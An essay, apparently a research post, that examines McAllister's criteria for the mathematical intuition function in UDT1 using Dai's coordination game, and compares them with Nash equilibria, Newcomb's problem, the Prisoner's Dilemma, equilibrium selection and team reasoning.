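Run 1 has to treat B as the other run's more likely output while run 2 treats A as more likely, or the reverse. An uncertain M therefore needs a weaker form of the asymmetry that a certain M needs.

McAllister could not have met the objection just by dropping the binary criterion, because the other two also require certainty in this game. The real utility is always 0 or 20, and an average of the two equals one of them only if all the weight is on it, so accuracy requires M to be certain about the output a run returns. Counterfactual accuracy explicitly requires a probability of 1 for the other output. An agent with well-matched tilts of 0.01 would expect 10.2, get 20, and fail the accuracy test. This seems unfair, because someone who gives an event a 51 percent chance has not made an error when it happens.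 Accuracy in this form is a sensible requirement only for an M that gives its predictions as certain, which is how McAllister had introduced it.

A weaker pair of criteria would allow for uncertainty and still leave only winning intuitions. They would require M to give more than half of its probability to the correct history, both for the output a run actually returns and for the other output under surgery. If run 1 returns A, then M must make A the more likely output of run 1, whichever output run 2 is evaluating. Returning B is worth more than 10 to run 2 and returning A is worth less than 10, so run 2 returns B and the agent wins. The same reasoning applies if run 1 returns B.

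McAllister's result therefore requires M to lean the right way, but not to be certain. The even-odds M fails the weaker criteria too. Nesov's doubt about certainty then becomes a doubt about where the lean would come from, since the rules of the game favour neither pair of letters.

### Adding a tie-breaker

McAllister replied that he had never claimed his list of criteria was complete. A builder would probably have others. Adding criteria can only rule out eligible functions, and every eligible function already wins. So any builder who accepts these three criteria, and has enough others to reach a decision, will build a winning agent. The other criteria don't need to include knowledge about which agents win.

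He thought a lexicographic tie-breaker like the one in UDT1.1 would be enough for Dai's game. For example, the builder could list the sixteen values of each remaining function in a fixed order, starting with M(1, A, E), and take the function with the larger value at the first place where they differ. The two functions differ at M(1, A, E), which is 0 in Case I A and 1 in Case II B, so this rule picks Case II B. Run 1 then returns B and run 2 returns A. A rule that took the smaller value would pick Case I A and win just as much.

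McAllister said that if a builder had no way to decide between the two, nobody would build the agent. But if the builder could decide, McAllister saw nothing unreasonable about giving the agent a certain M for this game.

A shared tie-breaker made the runs fail under the even-odds M because each run used it separately to choose a letter, so both got the same one. A tie-breaker solves the problem here because the builder uses it once, to choose a whole function that covers both inputs. The two eligible functions correspond exactly to the two best maps in UDT1.1, so choosing a function amounts to choosing a map. The runs still calculate separately, as UDT1 requires, but the builder has coordinated them in advance.

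This works only if both runs have the same M. McAllister had raised a related difficulty under Dai's original post about the game. Suppose the players have different source code, and their labels are a spade and a club instead of 1 and 2. Neither player can be sure how the other would order the two symbols. One commenter suggested alphabetical order, which puts clubs first, and another pointed out that spades conventionally come first. If the player with the spade follows the card-game convention and the player with the club follows the alphabet, each thinks it comes first, so both choose A and get nothing.

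The reply also assumes that the further criteria are compatible with the first three. Suppose a builder also requires M to treat the two runs alike, by giving each the same pattern of predictions about the other. This sounds reasonable, because swapping the labels of the runs would not change the game. The requirement allows only the four functions on the diagonal of the large table, from "always A" for both runs to "opposite" for both. All four lose, and none meets both accuracy and counterfactual accuracy, so no M satisfies both this symmetry requirement and McAllister's criteria.

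Nesov disagreed with the reply on a more basic point. In his view, M is a general algorithm that examines a world-program and estimates how likely each history is, given a possible output. It may give different probabilities when it has more time to compute. The builder chooses the algorithm and has to accept whatever values it produces for a particular game.

McAllister restated this position to check that he had understood it. If the nature of reasoning with limited resources determines M, an arbitrary rule like alphabetical order cannot settle what M should be. Someone who wants M to be binary in Dai's game has to explain why sound reasoning would produce certainty there. Nesov agreed with most of this. He did not think there had to be a single ideal M, but he insisted that the criteria for choosing an M should not be specific to one game.

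McAllister had no such explanation for the binary criterion, which he had defended only as plausible in such a simple problem. He also had doubts about counterfactual accuracy. He suspected other problems would require something far more subtle, and said he would not be surprised by a game in which this criterion ruled out every winning UDT1 algorithm.

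## When a criterion presupposes the answer

None of McAllister's three criteria states what the agent should do, but a criterion can build in an answer without stating it.

### Four ways of building in an answer

Suppose a theorist wants to use general criteria to show that the runs in Dai's game should return different letters. The answer can get into the criteria in several ways:

- Naming it: the theorist requires M to make run 1 return A and run 2 return B.
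- Disguising it: the theorist requires runs with different inputs to return different outputs. This sounds general, but in Dai's game it amounts to asking for one of the two winning pairs of letters.
- Selecting by it: the theorist draws up a long list of plausible criteria, checks them against the functions already known to win, and keeps the ones those functions pass.
- Relying on a disputed principle: the theorist requires M to ignore every connection between the runs that is not causal. People who believe in logical correlation reject this.

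We can tell whether a criterion names the answer by reading it. If the answer is disguised, we can detect it by changing the payoffs. For example, if the agent earned 20 for matching letters, the rule about different outputs would make it lose. If a theorist selected the criterion because it favors a certain answer, the wording won't show this, so we have to know how the theorist arrived at it. To tell whether a criterion relies on a disputed principle, we have to know who the opponents are.

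Causal decision theory may itself have been selected for the answer it gives. According to Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, the theory's inventors first devised it to justify taking both boxes. If so, the fact that it recommends taking both boxes is not evidence for it, although it may have other support.

### Begging the question

An argument begs the question if it assumes what it is meant to prove, but philosophers disagree about what counts as assuming it. On the simplest account, found in Irving Copi's textbook *Introduction to Logic*, an argument begs the question when its conclusion appears among its premises. This account covers a criterion that names the favoured action, but few other cases.

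*Two purposes of arguing and two epistemic projects* contrasts Copi's account of begging the question with Frank Jackson's, which starts from what an argument is for. One purpose is to tease out what follows from things people already believe, and another is to convince people who doubt the conclusion. For Jackson, an argument begs the question if it is unfit to convince because anyone who doubted the conclusion would also have background beliefs that made the evidence for the premises worthless.

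A reader who already thinks surgery is the right way to judge what would have happened can therefore learn from McAllister's elimination that only winning functions survive, which is not obvious beforehand. But a reader who rejects surgery has no reason to accept the list, however carefully McAllister worked through the cases.

David Sanford's *Begging the Question* also makes the charge depend on the audience, observing that we usually judge it by the beliefs of the person, or sort of person, to whom the argument is directed. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong developed this approach further in 1999. John Biro defended a more objective test, under which an argument begs the question if it uses a premise that we could know only after knowing the conclusion.

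On Biro's test, whether an argument begs the question depends on the reason for accepting its criterion, not on whether the theorist thought of the criterion before or after learning which functions win. The argument begs the question, no matter who hears it, if the only reason is that the criterion excludes the losers, but not if the reason is that predictions ought to be true. On Sanford's approach, even a criterion supported by an independent reason can beg the question against people who reject that reason.

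### Choosing criteria with the winners in view

Philosophers of science have a related debate about evidence. In the older usage, a theory *predicts* an observation if nobody had verified the observation when the theorist constructed the theory, and *accommodates* it otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) uses "predictivism" for the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it.

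*An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén, 2025) contrasts that older, temporal approach with the views of several philosophers, including John Worrall. Worrall asked whether the theorist had used the evidence to build the theory. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein published general relativity, but on Worrall's approach it can still support the theory fully if Einstein did not adjust the theory to fit it.

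A theorist who knows which functions win may therefore still propose criteria. But if the theorist used a particular function to find a criterion, that function's passing is no evidence for the criterion. Any support has to come from results the theorist did not use.

Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a fault only when the theorist's method fails to guard against overfitting, which means fitting a theory too closely to the noise in the data. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through ten measurements, errors included, and still predict the eleventh badly. A simpler curve that misses most of the points slightly may do better. On their view, someone who accommodates data while keeping the curve simple has done nothing wrong.

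Dai's game is a single data point, and finding criteria that fit it is not hard. If ties go to A, six of the sixteen certain functions win, and McAllister's criteria leave two functions, both winners. A pair picked at random has a one-in-eight chance of containing only winners (6/16 × 5/15). If a theorist tried eight lists of criteria unrelated to winning, and each left a random pair, the chance that at least one list left only winners would be about two in three. Real criteria don't pick functions at random, but this calculation shows why the number of lists a theorist tried matters.

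The same concern makes it dishonest to hide discarded lists of criteria. *State of the field*, a survey of work on novel prediction, describes a scientist who "predicts" data that she has already gathered. A natural explanation of why this is wrong is that she claims more support for her theory than she has. A theorist who discards seven lists of criteria and publishes the eighth as though it had come first does something similar.

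### The dominance argument in Newcomb's problem

The best-known argument for taking both boxes relies on a principle that can seem indisputable but is the point in dispute. Nozick set out the argument in 1969 and returned to it in 1974, replying to letters from *Scientific American* readers in a column that Gardner published as *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the problem, 89 would take only the opaque box and 37 would take both. Most of the others thought the situation was impossible, and a few recommended cheating.

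The predictor has already acted, and whether or not the million is in the opaque box, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. One action *dominates* another if it does better in every possible state, and it seems obvious that an agent should not choose a dominated action.

But that principle is false as it stands. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, describe an extortionist who offers to leave a driver's windshield alone for $10 and will otherwise smash it. Whether or not the windshield ends up broken, the driver is $10 better off if she hasn't paid, so not paying dominates paying. Yet she should pay, because a new windshield costs $1,000 and her payment affects whether she will need one.

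Dominance reasoning works only if the states do not depend on the action, and the two sides disagree about which kind of dependence matters. Many of the letter writers said the states must be probabilistically independent of the action. They are not in Newcomb's problem, because the million is much more likely to be there if the agent takes one box. Dividing the possibilities into "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" gives states that may be probabilistically independent of the action, but then neither action dominates, because one-boxing does better if the prediction is right and two-boxing does better if it is wrong.

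Nozick had considered and rejected this condition in his original essay. He imagined a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also makes people tend to be scholarly. The son somewhat prefers an academic career to professional baseball, but he chooses baseball because becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the choice of career cannot change who his father is. He concluded that dominance fails only when the action *influences* the state, and that the action does not do so in Newcomb's problem.

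This case gives the influence condition some support independent of Newcomb's problem, so the argument is not simply circular. However, a one-boxer can agree about the son without accepting the condition. Nozick admitted in a note to the 1969 essay that the son's preference for academic life seems to be as strong a sign of the gene as the choice itself. The son already knows his preference, so choosing baseball anyway would not make the gene less likely. Nozick also warned in 1974 that a clear case cannot settle a difficult one merely by resembling it, because whatever makes the difficult case difficult might also change the answer.

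The disputed step is easier to see in the formal version. Spencer and Wells define a state as causally act-independent if the agent knows that it obtains if and only if it would obtain under each available action. According to Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, Gibbard and Harper similarly treated a state S as causally independent of the choice between A and B when

(A > S) if and only if (B > S)

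where A > S again means that S would obtain if the agent did A. Fusco gives the matching rule for probabilities: if an agent is certain that S is causally independent of A, then supposing A leaves the probability of S unchanged.

These definitions use "would" in a *non-backtracking* sense, which rules out reasoning from an imagined action back to its earlier causes. Suppose an agent took both boxes and got $1,000. In this sense, if the agent had taken only the opaque box, it would still have been empty and the agent would have got nothing. A one-boxer may agree about everything that happened but reply that if the agent had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and the agent would have got the million.

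Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, notes that many people think the right choice depends on whether the one-boxer's conditional is true. John Martin Fischer claimed that two-boxers could accept that conditional and still rely on dominance, but Carlson argues that they cannot. If Carlson is right, the dominance argument needs the premise that the prediction would have been the same whatever the agent did, and a one-boxer who reasons by backtracking denies that premise.

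Neither side can settle the argument by appealing to expected utility because, as Spencer and Wells observe, one-boxers typically reject the causal formula and two-boxers typically reject the evidential one. Spencer and Wells support taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem but think that the causal dominance principle is false. In one of the cases they use to develop this objection, an agent must choose one of three things: an envelope containing $40, or one of two closed boxes, A and B, which contain $100 between them. A reliable predictor puts the full $100 in B if it expects the agent to take A, and in A if it expects the agent to take B. If it expects the agent to take the envelope, it puts $50 in each box. The boxes always contain $50 on average, so at least one of them has a causal expected value of $50 or more. But an agent who takes either box should expect to find it empty. Spencer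 and Wells say that the agent should take the envelope, although the causal formula favors a box, and they adapt such cases into counterexamples to causal dominance.

### Testing counterfactual accuracy

Counterfactual accuracy, the surgery test, does not specify a letter, explicitly or implicitly. If we change Dai's game so that the agent earns 20 for matching letters, the functions that meet all of McAllister's criteria are those that lead both runs to A or both to B. The criteria select different actions when the payoffs change, as general criteria should.

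Selection is harder to rule out. McAllister made surgery a criterion only after noticing that his handwritten M gave a sensible result under it. On Worrall's approach, M's passing does not support the criterion, because McAllister used M to find it. But he still had to work out what would happen to the other functions, and his discovery that no loser meets the full list gives the criteria some support. He is also unlikely to have chosen counterfactual accuracy only for its success, since it excludes several winners.

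Surgery also predates Dai's game. Judea Pearl and others had already used it to represent interventions in causal models. They set one variable from outside, cut it off from its usual causes, and leave the rest of the model alone. This makes it less likely that McAllister shaped the criterion to fit the game. It also means the criterion brings a causal account of "what would happen" into a discussion of logical correlation.

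An M that predicts matching letters from the copies cannot both be right about the actual runs and meet the criterion. If the letters really match, it fails the test, because surgery on one run leaves the other unchanged. It could pass only if the runs returned different letters, and then its prediction would be false.

Adding accuracy as a criterion rules out every kind of correlation in Dai's game. M then has to predict the other run's real letter no matter which letter it considers for this run, so it must treat the other run's letter as fixed, just as the two-boxer treats the prediction as fixed.

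### Whether surgery is the natural reading

A defender can say that surgery is what we mean when we ask what would happen if one thing changed. If a hardware fault flipped run 1's output from A to B, run 2 would carry on as before. We could even test this by running the world-program with one output overridden and recording the history. Stalnaker (1980) defended the causal reading of Newcomb's problem similarly. Someone who takes both boxes should bet against finding the million, but has no reason to wish they had chosen differently, since that would have changed only the fair betting odds, not the facts.

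The defence is stronger in Dai's game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, because the two runs in Dai's game receive different inputs. Many algorithms return B on input 1 and A on input 2, so changing one output without the other gives a pair of outputs that some algorithm could produce.

People who accept logical correlation reply that surgery addresses a different question. UDT1 uses the probability of a history *if the algorithm returns* a certain output, and when a fault flips the output, the algorithm has not returned it. The experiment with the overridden program shows what happens when a run stops following the algorithm, but the agent wants to know what follows if the algorithm itself returns B. If the same reasoning lies behind both outputs, a change in that reasoning could affect both.

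*Two-boxing is irrational* contains a related objection to the causal side. Once an agent expects to take both boxes, the only aim that could justify doing so is to get more than it *would* get by taking one. According to the paper, such an aim can justify an action only if, combined with the agent's beliefs, it gives rise to another aim that the agent can state without "would", and this aim does not. A causal theorist will reject that requirement, so this argument also depends on a disputed principle.

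Anyone who believes in logical correlation also has to say what replaces surgery. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks why the agent should not suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses A. This would be an ordinary supposition about which agent it is, rather than a mathematical falsehood. In Dai's game, though, the supposition that the agent is the kind that returns B on input 1 does not determine what it returns on input 2.

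A LessWrong commenter pointed out that UDT1 may beg the question in the opposite direction. In one world-program for a version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs S, the agent's own algorithm. In another, it runs S1, a separate constant with the same code. Both programs give the same payout for the output that S actually returns. But supposing that S returned something else changes the prediction in the first program and not in the second, so the first favours taking one box and the second favours taking both. The commenter thought the first program was correct but that someone still had to explain why. Another participant replied that the world-program is part of the problem description, so the problem is underspecified if two versions disagree. The commenter answered that the theory itself should determine what would follow from a different decision.

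McAllister could have avoided the dispute by requiring M to be right about what would happen, on whichever account of "would" is correct. Both sides could accept this criterion, but it excludes nothing until someone says which account that is. If the runs really would vary together, the neutral criterion also admits the one losing function that satisfies accuracy, in which each run predicts a matching letter.

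McAllister therefore needs surgery to eliminate that loser. Dai already agreed that the runs should return different letters, so the criterion does not presuppose which action is right. But it begs the question against anyone who thinks the runs' letters must match, because it counts that belief as an error without an argument that such a person could accept. Nesov objected to the criteria for a different reason, concerning certainty, and the criterion may not beg the question against him.

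## The same criteria applied to other games

McAllister applied the three criteria to only one game. Dai asked in the same thread whether they would also work for games between different players, which he saw as the real goal. McAllister replied that his comment was only about the original game.

We can test this by applying the criteria, exactly as he wrote them, to other games and checking whether the surviving intuitions still lead to the best result. We keep the criteria fixed so that we don't select them by their results.

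### Surviving intuitions and Nash equilibria

McAllister went through his cases one at a time, but a general rule follows from the definitions. Suppose the world-program runs the algorithm twice, on different inputs. Let U₁ and U₂ be the utilities that runs 1 and 2 assign to a history. (In Dai's game, both are the same function.) Let (a, b) be any pair of outputs, with a from run 1 and b from run 2. If the tie-breaker favours a and b wherever they tie with an alternative, then some binary M that meets all the criteria leads to (a, b) exactly when (a, b) is a pure Nash equilibrium.

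First, suppose that M meets the criteria and the runs return (a, b). Accuracy means that run 1's expected utility for returning a is U₁(a, b). Counterfactual accuracy means that its expected utility for any other output y is U₁(y, b), because surgery on run 1 leaves run 2 returning b. Since run 1 returned a, U₁(a, b) is at least as high as U₁(y, b) for every y. The same reasoning applies to run 2, so neither run could get a higher utility by changing only its own output.

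Suppose that (a, b) is a pure Nash equilibrium, and that M predicts run 2 returns b whatever run 1 does and run 1 returns a whatever run 2 does. Then, according to M, no other output would do better than a for run 1 or better than b for run 2. The runs return (a, b), and all of M's predictions are correct, including those about surgery.

The criteria therefore guarantee a win only if the game has a pure equilibrium and every such equilibrium is as good as possible. Dai's game meets both conditions.

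If the runs share one payoff, at least one winning M always survives, because the best combination of choices in a shared-payoff game must be a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, one player could improve on it by choosing differently. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, credit this observation to Marschak and Radner. A tie-breaker that ranks the outputs in a fixed order cannot remove every winner, because it can only replace one best pair with another that ranks higher, and eventually no higher-ranked pair remains. McAllister worried that counterfactual accuracy might rule out every winning agent, but this cannot happen if the runs share a payoff and receive different inputs.

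Losing procedures can also pass McAllister's criteria, however. Team theory, which studies groups with a common goal, calls a set of choices *person-by-person optimal* if no member can improve the result by changing their own choice alone. *Centralized Versus Decentralized Team Games of Distributed Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) notes that every optimal set of choices has this property. But some sets that have it are not optimal, and McAllister's criteria test only for person-by-person optimality.

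### Games with a shared payoff

If the payoffs in Dai's game are reversed so that matching letters earn 20, the criteria select matching letters instead of different ones. The equilibria are then (A, A) and (B, B), both worth 20, so the criteria still guarantee a win.

Emmons and colleagues describe a less abstract pair of games with the same structures. Two self-driving taxis can each serve people going home or people going to work. If the groups are small, the taxis do best by splitting up, as in Dai's game. If each group is large enough to need two taxis, both taxis have to go to the same place. McAllister's criteria give the right result in both versions.

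McAllister's criteria also work in a game from the comments on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, a LessWrong post about games in which all players have the same utility function. An experimenter tells Alice and Bob, in separate rooms, which of two buttons to press. Each gets $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Suppose the experimenter names a different button for each. An unrestricted M might predict that each player will obey only if the other disobeys. Both options then look worth $100, and an unlucky tie-breaker could make both players disobey. The criteria exclude this M because the only equilibrium is for both to obey.

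A small change to Dai's game makes the criteria fail. In a variant mentioned in the same comments, both runs prefer one winning pair to the other. Suppose (A, B) is worth 20 and (B, A) is worth 10. Both are still equilibria, since a run that switched alone would get nothing. An M that predicts B from run 1 and A from run 2 therefore makes no false predictions and meets all the criteria, but gets only 10 of the possible 20.

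The criteria also fail in Alice and Bob's matching-button game, where each player gets $100 if both press 1 and $200 if both press 2. Suppose M predicts that the other player will press 1 whatever happens. Each player then expects $100 from button 1 and nothing from button 2, so both press 1 and get the $100 they expected. Under surgery, a player who pressed 2 would get nothing, also as expected.

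In Dai's game, any further rule for choosing among the survivors would produce a winner, but some would not here. A builder who uses a "lowest first" rule gets $100 per player. A "highest first" rule would earn $200, but renumbering the buttons could change that.

The criteria also reject some intuitions that earn $200 in this game, while keeping one that earns $100. Under an M that gives even odds to the other player's buttons, button 1 is worth 0.5 × 100 = $50 and button 2 is worth 0.5 × 200 = $100. Both players press 2 and get $200, but they expected $100, so M fails the accuracy test. An M that predicts "the same button as mine" also leads both players to press 2, and it correctly predicts the $200. But if the players have different inputs, it fails counterfactual accuracy, because surgery on one player would leave the other pressing 2.

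### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the labels on the inputs

In his question to McAllister, Dai used these payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Run 2 cooperates | Run 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Run 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Run 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose each run values only its own payoff. This extends McAllister's formalism, in which an agent has one utility function for all inputs. If the runs receive inputs 1 and 2, only mutual defection meets the criteria. An M that led both runs to cooperate would have to predict that a run defecting alone would get 5, which is more than the 3 it gets from mutual cooperation, so the run would defect.

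Now suppose both runs receive the same input. McAllister defined surgery as changing what the algorithm returns on one input, so it now changes both runs. M has to predict 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and the algorithm cooperates. (The minimal standard alone is enough here, because a history in which the runs differ contradicts either output.)

Giving the two players different numbers therefore lowers their payoffs from 3 to 1, although the numbers do not affect the rewards. This is a serious weakness because an input includes everything an agent remembers and observes, so two copies in the physical world would almost always have slightly different inputs, such as different clock readings.

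A builder might want the agent to ignore details that do not affect the payoffs, such as the labels 1 and 2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ignoring the labels gives mutual cooperation, while using them leads to mutual defection. The labels do not affect the payoffs in Dai's game either, but the agent wins that game by using them, because without them both runs return the same letter and get nothing.

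Emmons and colleagues contrast Nash equilibria with symmetric optima, which only have to withstand changes that all the players make together. They prove that in games with a shared payoff, any symmetric optimum is also a Nash equilibrium if players may randomise, even if it is only better than the symmetric alternatives close to it. The theorem does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma with separate payoffs, where the two tests select different strategies.

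If each run values the total instead, mutual cooperation is worth 6, one defection 5, and mutual defection 2. Cooperating is then better whatever the other run does, so only mutual cooperation survives, with or without labels. This does not hold for every Prisoner's Dilemma. If mutual defection gave each run 2.8 instead of 1, the total would be 5.6, and a run that cooperated alone would lower it to 5, so mutual defection would survive as well.

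UDT1.1 can reach a similar result without assuming that the runs care about each other. Suppose that, before seeing its label, a run is equally likely to be run 1 or run 2 and knows that the other run uses the same map. Cooperating on both inputs is worth 3, defecting on both is worth 1, and cooperating on one while defecting on the other is worth (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, so the best map cooperates on both. But a run has to keep valuing payoffs this way after it sees its label, because a run that then cared only about the player it turned out to be would prefer to defect.

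Decision theorists disagree about whether mutual defection counts as a failure. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a prisoner and her clone, who each get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. Schwarz accepts that rational clones would both confess and spend five years in prison. A causal theorist can therefore say that the criteria work when the players have different inputs but go wrong when the players have the same input.

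### Runs with conflicting preferences

Dai's question also included a harder coordination game, without randomisation:

| | Run 2 returns C | Run 2 returns D |
|---|---|---|
| **Run 1 returns C** | 0, 0 | 4, 5 |
| **Run 1 returns D** | 5, 4 | 0, 0 |

Both equilibria, (C, D) and (D, C), survive. In the original game, each run did equally well under either winning pair, so an arbitrary tie-breaker did no harm. Here, a tie-breaker gives one run 5 and the other 4, and Dai could see no principled way to choose. If each run had its own builder, and each builder chose the surviving M that favoured their own run, both runs would return D and get nothing.

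A fair coin visible to both runs would give each of them 4.5 on average. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) suggests that when a game has two mirror-image solutions, the payoffs alone should be enough to justify an even mixture of them. But the coin has to be part of the game, and Dai's version doesn't include one.

*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* connects this difficulty to UDT agents choosing their policies before looking at any information. This helps against an opponent who adapts. If run 1 could commit to D in Dai's game, an adaptive run 2 would do best by returning C. But two UDT agents would both try to commit first, and neither could base its policy on what the other had done. The post compares this to coordinating by writing decisions on slips of paper at the same time.

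One commenter concluded that there is no best way to play such games, because players may aim for different equilibria and the best choice then depends on whom one is playing. A reply objected to treating equilibria as given. The concept of a Nash equilibrium relies on players somehow knowing which equilibrium they are in, which is doubtful when there are several. The post suggests that players need to learn what to expect from each other, perhaps by playing many times or imagining that they do. But repeated play also has many equilibria, some of them very bad.

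If the runs have directly opposed interests, there may be no M that meets the criteria. Suppose run 1 gets 1 if the letters match and run 2 gets 1 if they differ. Whatever letters they return, one of them could gain by switching, so there is no pure equilibrium and no M meets the criteria. Weakening the criteria so that M need only lean towards the correct history does not help. Run 1 would then have to match run 2's letter while run 2 differed from run 1's, which is impossible. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise, but McAllister's runs are deterministic.

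The table gives the results for both kinds of input. With one shared input, the runs must return the same output.

| Game | What survives with inputs 1 and 2 | Do the criteria guarantee the best result? | Result with one shared input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai's game | different letters, worth 20 | yes | 0 |
| Payoffs reversed | matching letters, worth 20 | yes | 20 |
| Matching buttons | both press 1 ($100 each) or both press 2 ($200 each) | no | $200 each |
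| Prisoner's Dilemma, own payoffs | mutual defection, 1 each | no, if mutual cooperation is best | 3 each |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, total payoff | mutual cooperation, total 6 | yes | total 6 |
| Dai's harder game | (C, D) and (D, C) | no agreed best result | 0 each |
| Opposed interests | nothing | no | 1 for run 1, 0 for run 2 |

### Choosing the best equilibrium

The matching-button game suggests a fourth criterion. If several intuitions meet the first three criteria, choose the one that leads to the best equilibrium. This criterion does not specify a button, and its answer changes with the payoffs. But when the runs share a payoff, the best equilibrium is the best result available in the game. The criterion then amounts to "choose a winning M", and the proof that the agent wins does not use the other three.

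It also seems to confuse predicting with wishing. M is supposed to estimate what would happen, and how much the agent would like a result is normally no reason to expect it. A defender can reply that the predictions of either surviving function come true because both runs use it, so choosing the better function doesn't make M less accurate. This is a good reply if one builder supplies M to both runs. If Bob's program comes from someone else, Alice's M has to predict what that program does, regardless of how good it would be for both of them to press 2.

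Game theorists have argued about a similar principle for decades. Gold and Colman (2018) review the debate in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*. They call an outcome *payoff-dominant* if it gives every player more than any other outcome does. The matching-button game is what Michael Bacharach named a "Hi-Lo" game. In experiments on such games, almost everyone chooses the high option. But standard game theory does not imply that players should choose it, because Alice has a reason to press 2 only if she has a reason to expect Bob to press 2, and Bob is in the same position.

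John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten filled this gap in 1988 by adding an axiom, the payoff-dominance principle, which requires rational players to choose a payoff-dominant equilibrium whenever one exists. According to Gold and Colman, Harsanyi and Selten acknowledged that this was an unsatisfactory, temporary fix. The axiom gives the expected answer without explaining why a rational player should act on it.

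Robert Aumann raised a further objection with his version of the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hunt hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

In the stag hunt, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is for both hunters to hunt stag, but both hunting hare is also an equilibrium and is much safer. A hunter should choose stag only if the probability q that the other will do so satisfies 9q > 8q + 7(1 − q), which means q > 7/8. Aumann pointed out that agreeing to hunt stag would not solve this, because each hunter wants the other to hunt stag whatever they plan to do themselves, so a promise to hunt stag is no evidence that the speaker will. Gold and Colman report that this argument persuaded Harsanyi to abandon the payoff-dominance principle.

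Aumann's argument does not apply to the matching-button game. If Bob intends to press 1, he wants Alice to press 1 too, so he has no reason to tell her that he will press 2. The payoff-dominance principle is more plausible there than in the Stag Hunt, although the axiom covers both.

In an example from Emmons and colleagues, choosing the best equilibrium raises a different problem, because several equilibria tie for best. Ten robots each choose a, b or c. They earn 1 if all choose a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c. Otherwise they earn nothing. The ten best equilibria differ only in which robot chooses b. If the robots have no way to settle on the same one, each could choose b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise. Exactly one robot would then choose b with probability 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent. They would do much better by all choosing a, which earns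 slightly less than the best equilibria but needs no tie-breaker.

A builder could instead look for a rule that doesn't mention the best result, but such a rule may not reliably find it. For example, M could start with even odds on the other run's choices, work out the best reply, predict that the other run will choose it too, and repeat until the prediction stops changing. In the matching-button game, this leads both players to press 2. In the Stag Hunt, stag is worth 4.5 at even odds and hare is worth 7.5, so both hunters choose hare and get 7 each instead of 9. In Dai's original game, the prediction never stops changing.

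Longer procedures have similar problems. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses a modified version of Harsanyi and Selten's method. This version finds all the equilibria of a game, filters them for efficiency, symmetry and low risk, and breaks any remaining ties with a further procedure. It produced a single solution for 1,487 of the paper's 1,500 sampled games. But the symmetry filter would remove both winning pairs from Dai's game, leaving only the equilibrium in which each run picks a letter at random and the average payoff is 10.

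*Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2026) derives the payoff-dominant outcome without making it an axiom. Players in its model prepare an action, receive a signal and can then revise their plans. As the model's parameters approach their limits, the probability of the payoff-dominant outcome approaches 1 in every equilibrium. This explains how players could reach the better result, but it depends on opportunities to scout and revise that the runs in Dai's game do not have.

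### Team reasoning

Bacharach and Robert Sugden explained the choice of the high option by having each player ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the other player will do?" Each player then does their part. *What Is Team Reasoning?* quotes a definition in which a team reasoner compares whole combinations of the team's actions against a common objective. In the matching-button game, the best combination is for both to press 2, so each team reasoner presses 2.

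Gold and Colman conclude that the players have to see the team as the agent, as well as want what is good for it. Caring about the other player would not be enough, because Alice and Bob always receive equal amounts, so the game stays the same however much weight each gives to the other's payoff.

UDT1.1 makes a change similar to team reasoning's when it compares whole input-output maps instead of one run's outputs. Team reasoning also needs a tie-breaker in the same cases as UDT1.1. Gold and Colman's team reasoners play their part in the best combination only if there is exactly one, and Dai's game has two best combinations.

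Bacharach and Sugden disagree about when team reasoning applies. For Bacharach, whether someone thinks as part of a team is a psychological fact about how they see the situation. A team reasoner in the Prisoner's Dilemma who wants to maximise the total payoff should cooperate even with someone certain to defect, because the total is then 5 rather than 2, although the cooperator gets nothing. Sugden thinks that players should reason as a team only if they have assurance that the others will too, and only for mutual benefit. In his later work, a convention can count as a solution if it is better for everyone than what each could secure alone, even if another convention would be better still. Both players pressing button 1 can then be a solution, so this version of team reasoning no longer selects only the $200 outcome.

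*Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* objects that team reasoning is too general. A theorist can justify any Pareto-optimal outcome by inventing a team objective for it. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no alternative would make one player better off without making another worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an objective that gives nine-tenths of the weight to the first player is worth 3 if both cooperate but 4.5 if the first defects and the second cooperates. Being able to choose the objective gives the theorist much the same freedom that Nesov complained about when McAllister chose M by hand.

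This objection is weak when the players receive the same payoff. Any objective that rises with their payoffs ranks $200 each above $100 each, so a theorist can't change that ranking by choosing a different one. In this case, team reasoning presupposes that each player should act as part of the team, but not that they should press a particular button.

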